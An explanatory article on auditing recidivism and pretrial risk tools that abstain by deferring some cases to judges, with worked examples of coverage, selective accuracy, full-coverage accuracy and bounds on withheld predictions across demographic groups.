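# Auditing a recidivism prediction tool for unequal accuracy across groups when it leaves some cases to judges

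## What is a recidivism tool that abstains, and what can be compared across groups?

A recidivism prediction tool uses statistics to estimate how likely a person who has come before the criminal courts is to offend again within a set period. Judges use such tools when choosing a sentence, court staff when deciding whom to release before trial, and prison staff when preparing parole decisions. Most of the tools resemble a points table: an official enters facts about the person's age and record, the tool turns them into a score or a probability, and fixed cut-offs turn that number into a label such as low, medium or high risk.

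A tool can also have a rule for declining to predict, which researchers call abstention or deferral. The case then goes to a judge, who decides it without the tool's prediction. A tool that is often wrong about a certain kind of case does less damage if it makes no prediction there. But abstention makes the tool harder to audit, because when it predicts only some cases, there are several ways to measure its accuracy for each demographic group, and they can give conflicting results.

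### What goes in and what comes out

Pennsylvania has published how its sentencing tool works. The Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing brought the tool into effect on July 1, 2020. According to the Pennsylvania Code's *Preliminary provisions*, the inputs are age, gender, the number and types of prior convictions, the type of the current offence, whether the person has more than one current conviction, and any juvenile record that counts towards sentencing. The commission left out race and also county, which many commentators regarded as a proxy for race. People with fewer than 5 points are low risk, those with 12 or more are high risk, and everyone in between is "typical". Recidivism means being rearrested in Pennsylvania for a felony or misdemeanor within three years of release or of a community sentence, and convicted as a result.

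Any accuracy figure depends on a definition of this kind, and the definitions vary. RisCanvi, the tool used in Catalan prisons, counts only people who return to prison under a new sentence within five years. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, object to tools that count re-arrests, because arrest rates are often unequal across demographic groups. A tool can correctly predict whether someone will be re-arrested and still be wrong about whether they will reoffend.

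Pretrial tools are closely related to recidivism tools. Kentucky's estimates whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again while on bail. New York City's estimates only whether the defendant will come to every court date, so it is not a recidivism tool, but it is used at the same point in a case and raises many of the same problems. Both are relevant here because they have features that resemble abstention.

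### How an abstention rule works

Suppose a tool estimates a 55% chance that a person will reoffend. Without abstention, it compares 55% with a cut-off, say 50%, and prints "high risk". A tool that can abstain also computes a deferral score and compares it with a threshold to determine whether to give an answer. The simplest deferral score is the distance between the probability and the cut-off, here 5 percentage points. If the threshold is 20 points, the score is below it, so the tool prints nothing and the case goes to a judge.

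*From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (Canetti, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) describes an equivalent rule with two thresholds. The tool predicts reoffending above the upper threshold (70% in this example), predicts no reoffending below the lower one (30%), and defers everyone in the middle. Widening the middle band sends more people to judges and usually leaves the tool with easier cases. The thresholds may also differ between groups.

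A deferral score need not measure doubt. Canetti and colleagues study a second family of rules that defer people at random, with a probability that depends on their score and group, so these rules can defer people whose predictions are fairly certain. They also cite Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, who distinguish "rejecting" a case, which ignores who will handle it next, from "deferring" it, which takes account of that person's biases. In all these designs the tool computes a probability before it abstains, so a withheld prediction exists and an auditor may be able to recover it.

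### How common abstention is in practice

Formal abstention seems to be rare in deployed criminal justice tools, though no published survey appears to have counted it. The clearest working example comes from immigration detention, where U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a program called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend whom to detain. DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) counted 228,095 cases between July 2012 and December 2013. In 41,971 of them (18.4%), the tool made no recommendation and referred the case to a supervisor. Evans and Koulish obtained the algorithm after years of litigation, and their *Manipulating Risk* (2020) reports that people with moderate risk profiles got the output "supervisor to determine". This is the two-threshold rule, although the DHS OIG report notes that the tool also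 referred high-risk people with serious medical problems. Supervisors still seem to have seen the risk levels, so the tool withheld only its recommendation. As far as the public record shows, a recidivism tool that hides its prediction altogether when it is too uncertain exists only as a design in research papers.

ICE has also changed how often the tool abstains. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) studies a June 2017 change in which the agency removed "release" as a possible recommendation and cut the rate of referrals to a supervisor by two-thirds. Actual releases fell from around 10% to around 5% of decisions. The tool stayed in use and, according to the trade outlet HSToday, recommended detention for 339,478 people in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. The abstention rate is therefore a setting that an agency can change overnight for reasons unrelated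 to uncertainty.

Several looser arrangements resemble abstention, and an auditor who lumps them together will miscount.

New York City's pretrial release assessment recommends release for people with high scores, recommends against it for people with low scores, and has a middle category called "Consider all options". According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Guide to Pretrial Release Assessment* (2026), each person starts with 25 points and loses some for things like missed court dates, recent convictions or having no phone. The middle category covers felony cases with 12 to 15 points and violent felony cases with 16 to 18. The court still receives the score and the matching estimate, for example that 72 of 100 people with 16 to 18 points make all their court dates, so only the recommendation is missing. The category does not track how uncertain the prediction is. At 16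 points, a person charged with a misdemeanor gets a release recommendation and a person charged with a violent felony does not, although the estimate is the same for both. Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) add in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* that defendants charged with violent felonies turn up for court more reliably than other defendants. A group that faces more violent felony charges would be placed in the middle category more often at identical scores.

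Pennsylvania's tool flags people at the extremes of risk so that the judge will find out more about them, which is the reverse of abstaining on uncertain cases. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument recommendation*, the commission makes no additional recommendation for typical-risk people, who are about 78% of the total, so the tool can look as if it abstains. For low-risk people (18%) and high-risk people (4%), the sentencing form carries the note "Additional Information Recommended". The form does not disclose which of the two categories applies, and the judge never sees a risk prediction for anyone. Goldrosen and Strange (2025), in *Legitimacy and Risk Assessment at Sentencing*, also describe the tool's purpose as guidance on which cases need further evaluation.

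Kentucky comes closer to splitting cases between an automatic process and judges. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) describes a protocol, mandatory since 2017, under which court staff release low- and moderate-risk people charged with nonviolent, nonsexual misdemeanors without calling a judge; the Kentucky Department of Pretrial Services adds certain low-level felonies to the list. Everyone else goes to a judge within 24 hours. The judge sees the risk scores, so again nothing is withheld, and the automatic process can lead only to release. The sorting happens after people have been booked into jail.

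In an override, unlike an abstention, the tool gives a recommendation and a person departs from it. Overrides are common. Hausman cites work by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges overrode 57% of recommendations for diversion and 27% of recommendations against it. ICE officers overrode the detention tool 49,861 times in the inspectors' data, which DHS OIG reports as 21.9%. That is a percentage of all 228,095 cases, including those with no recommendation to override. Among the 186,124 cases that had one, the rate is about 27%. If all cases are counted, a tool that abstains more will show a lower override rate even if officers trust it no more than before.

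The last group is people whom the tool may not score. Pennsylvania excludes cases in which drunk driving is the most serious offence. New York City issues no recommendation when the charge is murder, escape or bail jumping, when the person is already in custody, or when information is missing. Its staff also never interview people who get a ticket to appear in court later, which happened in 24% of misdemeanor and lowest-class felony cases in 2022, according to research cited by Goh and colleagues. These exclusions result from a rule or a gap in the file. It is best for an auditor to count them separately from deferred cases, because there is often no withheld prediction to recover.

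### Error rates, calibration and why they conflict

Even when a tool makes a prediction in every case, "equally accurate" has competing meanings. The false positive rate is the share labeled high risk among people who do not reoffend, and the false negative rate is the share labeled low risk among people who do. A tool is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. If a tool outputs only "high" or "low", the equivalent requirement is that people with the same label should reoffend at the same rate in every group.

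These properties conflict when groups reoffend at different rates, as they generally do. Singh and Castillo report recidivism of 50% for people under 30 and 36% for older people among 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons. For a simpler example, suppose 500 of 1,000 younger people reoffend and 200 of 1,000 older people do. The tool labels 500 of the younger people high risk, and 350 of those reoffend. It therefore misses 150 of the 500 reoffenders, a false negative rate of 30%, and wrongly labels 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30%. If 70% of the older people labelled high risk must also reoffend, and the tool must again miss 30% of reoffenders, it has to label exactly 200 older people high risk, of whom 140 reoffend. The other 60 are false positives among the 800 older people who do not reoffend, a rate of 7.5%. Raising that rate to 30% to match the younger group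 would mean 240 false positives, and then only 37% of the older people labelled high risk would reoffend.

For a tool that gives probabilities, suppose p is the share of a group that reoffends, y is the average probability the tool gives to those who reoffend, and x is the average it gives to those who do not. If the tool is calibrated, its probabilities add up to the number of reoffenders, so p·y + (1 − p)·x = p. Rearranged, this is x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same p, unless x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction, where the tool gives every reoffender 100% and everyone else 0%. Canetti and colleagues credit the impossibility result to Chouldechova and to Kleinberg and colleagues. It was central to the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use.

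Abstention can partly avoid the impossibility. Canetti and colleagues prove that a tool with calibrated scores can equalize both error rates across groups, as well as how often each label is correct, among the cases it decides. One way is to defer people from each group, with probabilities that depend on their scores, until the remaining scores have the same distribution in both groups. Any single cut-off then makes all of these measures equal. But the deferred people still need a decision, and they point out that equality on the decided cases guarantees nothing about the process as a whole. The impossibility applies again in full once the judge's decisions are included.

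### Five quantities, with an example

An auditor of an abstaining tool can compare five quantities across groups. The following example has two groups, A and B, of 1,000 people each.

*Coverage* is the share of cases for which the tool gives a prediction. The tool gives one for 900 cases in group A and 500 in group B.

*Accuracy on decided cases*, which the technical literature calls selective accuracy, is the share of the tool's predictions that turn out correct. The tool gets 720 of 900 right in group A and 400 of 500 in group B.

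*The judge's accuracy on deferred cases* is the share of those cases that judges get right. Judges get 60 of 100 right in group A and 300 of 500 right in group B.

*Full-coverage accuracy* is the accuracy the tool would have had if it had made a prediction for every case. Calculating it requires the predictions the tool withheld. In group A, 55 of the 100 withheld predictions would have been correct, and in group B, 250 of 500.

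*Whole-system accuracy* counts the tool where it decided and the judge where it deferred.

| Quantity | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 900/1,000 = 90% | 500/1,000 = 50% | 40 points |
| Accuracy on decided cases | 720/900 = 80% | 400/500 = 80% | none |
| Judge's accuracy on deferred cases | 60/100 = 60% | 300/500 = 60% | none |
| Full-coverage accuracy | (720 + 55)/1,000 = 77.5% | (400 + 250)/1,000 = 65% | 12.5 points |
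| Whole-system accuracy | (720 + 60)/1,000 = 78% | (400 + 300)/1,000 = 70% | 8 points |

The tool is 80% accurate for both groups on the cases it handles, and judges are 60% accurate for both groups on the rest. Members of group B still get a wrong decision 30% of the time, against 22% for group A. All of that gap comes from coverage, because whole-system accuracy is an average of the two rates weighted by how many cases each handles, and judges handle a far larger share of group B's cases. If the tool covered 90% of group B at the same 80% accuracy, and judges stayed at 60% on the rest, the gap would vanish. But the withheld predictions in group B were right only half the time, which suggests that the tool could not maintain 80% accuracy at that coverage, at least without better data or a better model.

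Accuracy also combines false positives (people wrongly labelled high risk) with false negatives (reoffenders the tool missed). The tool makes 180 errors on decided cases in group A and 100 in group B. The table would look the same if all the errors in A were false positives and all those in B were false negatives. An auditor should therefore calculate false positive and false negative rates, as well as accuracy, for the decided cases, the deferred cases and all cases together.

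Measuring a judge's accuracy takes particular care because judges make decisions and usually don't state predictions. To score them, the auditor has to treat detention as a prediction that the person will reoffend and release as a prediction that they won't. This is sometimes clearly wrong. Goh and colleagues explain that judges in New York State may set bail only to make sure people return to court, not because they seem dangerous to the public. Counting a New York bail order as a failed prediction of crime would therefore penalize the judge for a prediction that the law doesn't allow as a reason for bail.

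### The tool alone, or the decisions people receive

One view is that an audit should base its conclusion on the tool's own figures rather than on judges' decisions, because the tool's developer does not choose the judges, and judges differ a great deal. In New York City, when the assessment recommended release in a nonviolent felony case, judges in the Bronx granted it 72% of the time, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island granted it between 39% and 43% of the time. An audit of decisions would have reached different conclusions about the same tool in different boroughs.

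In violent felony cases in New York, the assessment recommended release for 78% of Black people, 78% of Hispanic people and 77% of white people. Among those recommended for release, judges released 26% of Black defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 43% of white defendants. Controlling for criminal history, housing and other factors narrowed the gap between Black and white defendants from 17 points to 9. Goh and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether judges consulted the assessment. Similar recommendation rates do not prove that the tool is equally accurate across groups, but it seems an unlikely source of the disparity in releases.

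The opposing view starts from the defendant, who experiences one decision and has no reason to care which part of the system produced it. On this view, a tool's accuracy on the cases it answers overstates how well it performs, because the hard cases are left out. The ICE episode supports this view by showing how hard it can be to separate a tool from the people who use it. Changing the recommendations the tool could make was enough to halve releases, even though officers were still formally free to decide otherwise.

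In the worked example, judging the tool alone gives no accuracy gap if the withheld predictions are excluded but the largest gap in the table if they are counted, so it is not automatically the lenient option. A developer can fairly object to having the tool marked on predictions it was built to withhold, but agencies do change the settings that determine which ones are withheld. When ICE cut referrals by two-thirds, the tool began making recommendations in the kinds of cases it had previously sent to supervisors without one. An auditor could have used full-coverage accuracy, which counts the withheld predictions, to judge how good those new recommendations were likely to be for each group.

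The disagreement depends largely on who is responsible for the deferral rule. Judges are responsible for their own mistakes, but whoever set the threshold is responsible for sending them half of group B and a tenth of group A, so coverage by group belongs in the audit on either view. Whole-system accuracy is the better guide to whether a court should keep using the arrangement, since it describes what happens to people there. The tool's own figures are more useful to a developer who wants to repair the model, or to a second court thinking of buying it, because the judges will be different.

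## Can abstention hide or widen a gap between groups?

Abstention can hide or widen a gap in accuracy between groups. In the worked example, it hid the tool's lower accuracy for group B. With other data, the same kind of rule can widen the gap, or even reduce accuracy for the group that already had the lowest. The outcome depends on whether the tool makes most of its mistakes about each group with low or high confidence.

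### How dropping uncertain cases changes accuracy

Suppose a tool predicts 1,000 cases in one group and gets 800 right. It then defers its 200 least confident cases to judges, including 110 it would have got right. It is now right on 690 of the 800 cases it still decides, so its accuracy on decided cases rises from 80% to 86%. In a second group of 1,000, the tool gets 650 right, including 120 of the 200 least confident. Deferring those 200 raises accuracy only from 65% to 66%. Accuracy rose in both groups and coverage is 80% in both, but the gap grew from 15 points to 20. If 150 of the second group's 650 correct predictions had been among the deferred cases, accuracy there would have fallen to 62.5%.

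Abstention raises the tool's accuracy for a group only if the tool would be less accurate on the cases it leaves to judges than on the cases it keeps. This is usually true for the whole population, which is why abstention is popular, but it may not be true for every group.

### Confident mistakes

The evidence that this happens in practice goes back to Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They used five sets of images and texts, none about recidivism, and nobody, real or simulated, decided the deferred cases. They chose data in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right answer. One task was to detect fluid around the lung in 156,848 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat that condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube and confidently miss patients who have fluid but no tube. The other tasks,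 with the misleading clue in parentheses, were identifying hair colour in photos of faces (gender), detecting toxicity in online comments (a mention of Christianity), telling waterbirds from landbirds (the background) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (negation words).

Their groups combine the right answer with the clue, such as "fluid, no tube". In criminal justice, an equivalent group would be "Black defendants who do not reoffend", and the tool's accuracy in that group is 100% minus its false positive rate for Black defendants. The findings are therefore more directly relevant to error rates by race than to overall accuracy by race.

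Jones and colleagues trained standard neural networks without group information, then had them abstain on more and more cases. They measured confidence as ½·log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to its own answer, so a 50% answer scores zero. As abstention increased, average accuracy rose on all five datasets. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell on face photos, and moved up and down on X-rays, comments and bird images. On sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% as the share of all cases answered dropped from 100% to 50%, but accuracy for the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 20. A second way of measuring confidence gave similar results.

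Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, which is the model's confidence, counted as positive when its answer is right and negative when it is wrong. At a threshold t, the model abstains on every case with a margin between −t and t. Its accuracy on decided cases is the share of cases above t divided by the combined share above t and below −t. Suppose a group's margins form a bell curve centred half a standard deviation above zero. The model starts at 69% accuracy for that group and reaches 82% once it defers every case within one standard deviation of zero. If the centre is half a standard deviation below zero, accuracy starts at 31% and falls to 18%, because abstention removes the least confident predictions first and confident mistakes outnumber confident successes among the rest. They prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold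 if it starts at 50% or more and falls steadily otherwise.

A group that starts above 50% accuracy can still fall behind. Jones and colleagues compared standard models with a benchmark that keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions at each threshold, but draws them at random without regard to group. The standard models did worse than this benchmark for the worst-served group. To match the benchmark, borderline cases would have to be much more common in that group than in the others. If the model is wrong about 40% of the worst-served group and 10% of the others, they must be at least four times as common. The group can therefore match the benchmark's accuracy only if the model abstains on a much larger share of its cases than of other groups' cases.

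They then tried group distributionally robust optimization, a training method that aims to reduce error for whichever group currently has the highest error. It requires group labels during training but not afterwards. The resulting models had much smaller gaps at full coverage, and abstention then improved accuracy for every group at close to the benchmark rate, with small shortfalls on the birds and the X-rays. This suggests that a developer should fix unequal accuracy before adding an abstention rule, since the rule is likely to widen any existing gap.

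Later work supports the warning but makes it less general. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) repeated the benchmark comparison on three ready-made models that match images to text. On the bird photos, the worst-served group's error rate clearly exceeded the benchmark in five of six set-ups, for example 28.1% against 22.7%. The paper found no clear excess on a second dataset, which covers 60 kinds of object in six settings. It also tested other deferral scores, with the models set to answer about 80% of cases. On the bird photos, one alternative score cut the shortfall in coverage for the least-answered group from 13–22 points to 4–6, but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On the second dataset, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5–7 points. An auditor therefore can't assume that a score that treats groups evenly in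 one court's data will do so in another's.

Recalibrating the tool is unlikely to help much. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that the usual methods rescale the confidence scores but barely change their order. If the tool decides the same share of cases as before, it therefore defers nearly the same people and still decides the cases where it is confidently wrong.

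### Equal on every measure, among the cases that remain

Jones and colleagues studied abstention designed without considering groups. An earlier method by Canetti and colleagues chooses which cases to defer so that the groups' remaining scores match.

Suppose a calibrated tool gives only two scores, 20% and 60%, and labels everyone with the higher score high risk. It gives the 60% score to 500 of 1,000 urban defendants and 200 of 1,000 rural defendants. It then defers 300 randomly chosen urban defendants with a 60% score and 300 randomly chosen rural defendants with a 20% score. In each group, it decides the remaining 700 cases, 200 with a 60% score and 500 with a 20% score.

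| Measure | Urban, all cases | Rural, all cases | Urban, decided cases | Rural, decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 76% | 74% | 74% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% | 17% | 17% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% | 45% | 45% |
| Reoffending among people labelled high risk | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Coverage is also equal, at 70%. The difference is now in the deferred cases, where 180 of the 300 urban defendants reoffend, compared with 60 of the 300 rural ones. The judges' decisions about those 600 people cannot change the two right-hand columns.

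For any number of scores, the tool should defer people with score s with probability 1 − (1 − D)·T(s)/P(s), where P(s) is the share of the group with that score, T(s) is the target share among the group's decided cases, and D is the fraction of the group deferred overall. For urban defendants who score 60%, this probability is 1 − 0.7 × (2/7)/0.5, or 60%, which gives the 300 deferrals above. Canetti and colleagues prove that this rule works for any target that uses only scores already present in the group. The tool has to know each person's group to apply it.

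Researchers tested deferral on COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 and two-year outcomes for 3,175 African-American and 2,103 white defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Making the remaining score distributions match required deferring about 36% of all cases when only African-American defendants were deferred. It required about 25% when only white defendants were deferred, which was more than 60% of them, and also about 25% when the same share of each group was deferred. In all three cases, the deferred people came mainly from the ends of the scale, where the tool was relatively confident. The researchers also tried the more familiar rule of deferring the middle of the scale, with separate thresholds for each race. This deferred fewer than 20% of cases and made each label about equally reliable for both races, but it held African-American defendants to a much stricter standard.

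These experiments include no judges, real or simulated, so they do not show what would have happened to the deferred defendants. Canetti and colleagues offer the method as a way to make a tool fairer, and argue that it is most defensible when deferred cases go to something more accurate than the tool, such as a better medical test. They doubt that bail judges are more accurate, and point out that a deferred defendant may have to stay in jail until another hearing.

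A tool built this way passes any comparison confined to decided cases, because its deferral rule was chosen to make it pass. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, developed a general method for adjusting an existing classifier to meet both a fairness target and an abstention target, and found that moderate abstention let it avoid the usual loss of accuracy. A developer who applied such a method in good faith would produce the same reassuring figures, and they would be true of the decided cases.

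### Abstention designed to narrow gaps

The more hopeful research asks what abstention could do for fairness if the rule took more into account than the tool's own doubt.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training the tool and its deferral rule together. The training loss counts the tool's error on each case it decides and the judge's error on each deferred case, plus an optional penalty for each deferral. Another penalty grows with the difference between groups in false positive and false negative rates. The tool therefore learns to decide an uncertain case itself if the judge is likely to do worse, and to defer less often for a group the judge is biased against.

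The experiments used the COMPAS data, with 7,718 cases for training and 3,309 for testing, and health insurance records. The recidivism outcomes were real, but a second neural network simulated the decision-maker, with an error rate of 24% compared with the tool's 29%. One variant of the decision-maker was trained to be heavily biased by race. Another had 30% of its predictions for younger defendants reversed, which made it less accurate overall than the tool. With all three decision-makers, learning to defer beat ordinary abstention, either on accuracy or on the balance between accuracy and fairness. When the decision-maker was less reliable for younger defendants, the tool learned to defer older defendants more often, and the best combinations were more accurate than either party alone. The most accurate combinations also had the highest accuracy for their worst-served subgroup, so the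 gains did not come at that subgroup's expense.

However, the simulated decision-maker had an advantage that no judge has. It was told whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, which is part of the outcome being predicted. The experiment shows that a tool can adapt to a decision-maker whose strengths and weaknesses appear in the training data, but not that judges have strengths of that kind. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) came somewhat closer to real decisions. It used predictions of reoffending that people made for 1,000 COMPAS cases after reading a description of each, although no one's liberty depended on those predictions. Its method made predictions more even between white and non-white defendants, but not always more accurate.

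Another approach is to abstain when the prediction depends too much on which data the model happened to be trained on. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) train many models, each on a random resample of the same data, and check whether the models agree about a given person. They define self-consistency as the chance that two such models give the same prediction. If B models split into B₀ predictions of "no" and B₁ of "yes", the estimate is 1 − 2B₀B₁/(B(B − 1)). It ranges from about 0.5 when the models split evenly to 1 when they all agree. With 101 models and a required level of 0.75, at least 87 must agree before the tool gives a prediction.

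When random forests were trained on different resamples of the COMPAS data, any two of them agreed less than 70% of the time for about half of the defendants. For almost a quarter, the models split nearly evenly, so the label depended on which resample the developer happened to use. The pattern was almost identical for white and non-white defendants, so a rule that deferred cases based on this disagreement would defer both groups at similar rates. Cooper and colleagues found unequal abstention to be uncommon across their datasets, so abstention does not always fall more heavily on one group.

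Abstention affected errors less evenly. With a simpler model, logistic regression, it cut false positives from 14.7% to 11.4% for non-white defendants and from 12.6% to 8.4% for white defendants. The gap widened from 2.1 to 3.0 points, a change well within the variation between repeated runs. A version that first averages batches of models, and so abstains less, had a gap of 1.8 points. Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the unfairness reported on such benchmarks disappears once researchers average over many models. That conclusion needs some caution, because their false positive figures appear to be shares of all cases rather than of people who did not reoffend. If so, they understate the gap for a group that reoffends more, since it has fewer non-reoffenders to mislabel. A court also uses one model at a time, and the individual models had very different error rates by group.

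Cooper and colleagues did not include human decisions, and they acknowledge that models can all make the same wrong prediction. Abstaining when models disagree would not remove the confident mistakes that Jones and colleagues describe. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark that tested this general approach, found that abstention lowered the error rate but did not make predictions more balanced between demographic groups.

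*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that directly targets confident mistakes. It first finds subgroups that get an unfavourable prediction at least 85% of the time, when otherwise similar people of another race or sex usually get a favourable one. For each person in such a subgroup, it then compares the 10 most similar people from a reference group, such as white men, with the 10 most similar people from outside it. If the share with good outcomes is more than 30 percentage points higher in the reference group, the method treats the prediction as unfair. It abstains if the unfair prediction is confident and reverses the prediction if it is not. An auditor would need to know about the reversals, because in those cases the tool's answer is the opposite of the underlying model's prediction.

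They tested the method on criminal cases from Wisconsin and on US income data, with 80% coverage as the target. The Wisconsin outcomes were real, and there were no human decisions beyond a few examples of how a reviewer might reason. With a random forest, the Wisconsin results were as follows. (Lenders and colleagues treat "will not reoffend" as the positive prediction, so what they call a false negative is a false positive here.)

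| Wisconsin data | No abstention | Abstains when uncertain | Abstains when uncertain or unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate: white | 20% | 14% | 14% |
| False positive rate: Black | 34% | 27% | 24% |
| False positive rate: other | 26% | 25% | 24% |
| False negative rate: white | 61% | 66% | 64% |
| False negative rate: Black | 51% | 53% | 56% |
| False negative rate: other | 55% | 54% | 56% |

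Ordinary abstention raised overall accuracy from 62% to 65% and reduced false positives for every group. But among white defendants who reoffended, the share the tool correctly identified fell from 39% to 34%, as the theory of Jones and colleagues predicts for a group that starts below 50%. The largest difference between groups in false negative rates grew from about 10 points to 13. The fairness check reduced it to 8, and cut the largest difference in false positive rates from 13 to 10. These gains are modest, and with XGBoost, another common type of model, the check made practically no difference. Lenders and colleagues attribute these results to an overly strict test of unfairness, and report nearly equal rates with a looser one.

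The income data gave a clearer result. Without abstention, the share of high earners whom the random forest wrongly predicted to have low incomes varied by 27 percentage points across groups defined by race and sex. Ordinary abstention widened that spread to 40 points, because it lowered the error rate for white men and raised it for Black women. With the fairness check, the spread was 20 points. Part of the narrowing came from a higher error rate for white men, which was 37%, compared with 33% without abstention.

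### Reading a report that covers only decided cases

Suppose a vendor reports 80% accuracy on decided cases for each of two groups. The tool may be equally good for both. It may be much worse for one group and defer more of that group's cases, as in the worked example. Or it may defer equal numbers from each group but choose different kinds of people, as in the urban and rural example. All three situations would produce the same report. Unequal figures are also ambiguous, because the gap may have existed when the tool decided every case or may have appeared when someone raised the threshold.

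Error rates on decided cases have the same weakness. Canetti and colleagues give the example of a tool that labels half of all non-reoffenders high risk. Its false positive rate on decided cases is 50% if it labels the other half low risk, but 100% if it defers them to judges, although it wrongly labels the same people either way. Counting deferrals as correct would give 50% both times, but that assumes judges never get those cases wrong.

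Reporting coverage by group exposes the first kind of concealment but not the second. To detect the second, the auditor needs to see how many people the tool deferred at each score. The auditor should also ask for results at several thresholds, because accuracy for the worst-served group can rise and then fall as coverage shrinks. Results for broad groups can hide differences between the smaller groups within them. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes existing abstention methods for checking only coarse groups, even though abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups unequally.

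Unequal coverage may also be a legal problem, even if the tool is equally accurate for every group on the cases it decides. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) analyse UK discrimination law using two case studies, one of them a hypothetical reoffending tool. They argue that a neutral-looking uncertainty threshold can have discriminatory effects by sending people from some groups to an unaided human decision more often. They would rather show the judge the uncertain prediction with a warning, although they say it is unclear whether judges would decide better that way.

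## How accurate would the tool have been on the cases it declined?

If the court or the vendor logged the withheld predictions, the auditor can easily calculate full-coverage accuracy, which includes them. The auditor checks every prediction, issued or withheld, against what the person went on to do. In the worked example, full-coverage accuracy is 77.5% for group A and 65% for group B.

If the log includes the predictions the tool withheld, an auditor can calculate its accuracy on the deferred cases without a statistical model, using only the log, the outcomes and each person's group. Nobody can observe whether a detained person would have reoffended if released, but we assume for now that the auditor knows the outcomes. The problem is harder when the auditor has the tool's past predictions and a list of the cases it deferred, but no record of the predictions it withheld.

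### Limits that need no assumptions

Without the log, the auditor still knows that the tool made 720 correct predictions for group A and withheld 100. If every withheld prediction was wrong, the tool's accuracy on all 1,000 cases would be 720/1,000, or 72%. If every one was right, it would be 820/1,000, or 82%. For group B, with 400 correct predictions and 500 withheld out of 1,000 cases, accuracy would be between 40% and 90%.

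The gap (A minus B) is lowest if A is at the bottom of its range and B is at the top, which gives 72 − 90 = −18 points. It is highest if A is at the top and B is at the bottom, which gives 82 − 40 = +42 points. The true gap of 12.5 points lies inside that range, but so do gaps of up to 18 points in group B's favour.

If c is coverage and a is accuracy on decided cases, full-coverage accuracy lies between c·a and c·a + (1 − c). The width of this range equals the share of cases deferred. For the accuracy gap between two groups, the width is the sum of their deferred shares, here 10 + 50 = 60 points. The economist Charles Manski developed limits of this kind for problems such as surveys that lose track of some respondents. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, proves that they are the narrowest possible without further assumptions and stresses that more data of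 the same kind does not narrow them. With a million group B cases at 50% coverage, an auditor would know both ends of the range precisely, but they would still be 50 points apart.

Molinari favours starting from the data alone and then adding assumptions, reporting how much each one narrows the range. If the auditor assumes that the withheld predictions would have been right at least half the time, the lower limits rise to 77% for group A and 65% for group B. If the auditor also assumes that they would have been no more accurate than the predictions the tool gave, which were 80% accurate for both groups, both upper limits fall to 80%. Accuracy for group A could then be anywhere from 3 points lower than for group B to 15 points higher, so the auditor still cannot say for certain which group the tool serves better. The second assumption is also doubtful for some of the groups an auditor worries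 about most, since Jones and colleagues found groups for which confident predictions were less accurate than unconfident ones.

### Treating abstentions as missing data

To get a single estimate rather than a range, the auditor has to infer how accurate the withheld predictions would have been from the ones the tool gave. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) shows when this is possible. One of its motivating examples is an agency that audits a recidivism tool for bias between demographic groups and can see the tool's past predictions and abstentions, but not the model or the deferral rule. The paper defines the "counterfactual score" as the accuracy the tool would have had if it had never abstained, and treats each abstention as a missing value, like an unanswered survey question.

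Choe and colleagues' target differs from an earlier measure by Condessa and colleagues, which counts an abstention as a success if the withheld prediction would have been wrong. Choe and colleagues compare two classifiers that are perfect on one half of the cases and abstain 80% of the time on the other half. If they never abstained, the first would be right on 80% of that second half and the second on 60%, so their full-coverage accuracy is 90% and 80%. The earlier measure gives them 66% and 72%, ranking the classifier with worse withheld predictions higher. That may suit a developer who is tuning a deferral rule, but it doesn't suit an auditor who wants to know how good the underlying predictions are for each group, because withholding bad predictions raises the score.

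Let S be 1 if the tool's prediction was or would have been right, and 0 otherwise. Let D be 1 if the tool decided the case and 0 if it deferred, and let X stand for the facts of the case. The auditor sees S only where D is 1. Choe and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the data identify the average of S over all cases.

- *Missing at random.* Among cases with the same X, whether the tool deferred has no connection with whether its prediction would have been right.
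- *Positivity.* For every kind of case, there is at least some minimum chance, ε, that the tool gives a prediction.

Positivity means that the auditor sees some predictions for every kind of case. If predictions are also missing at random, the ones the auditor sees are as accurate as the withheld ones for the same kind of case. The auditor can therefore measure accuracy for each kind using the cases the tool decided, then average the results over all cases, including the deferred ones.

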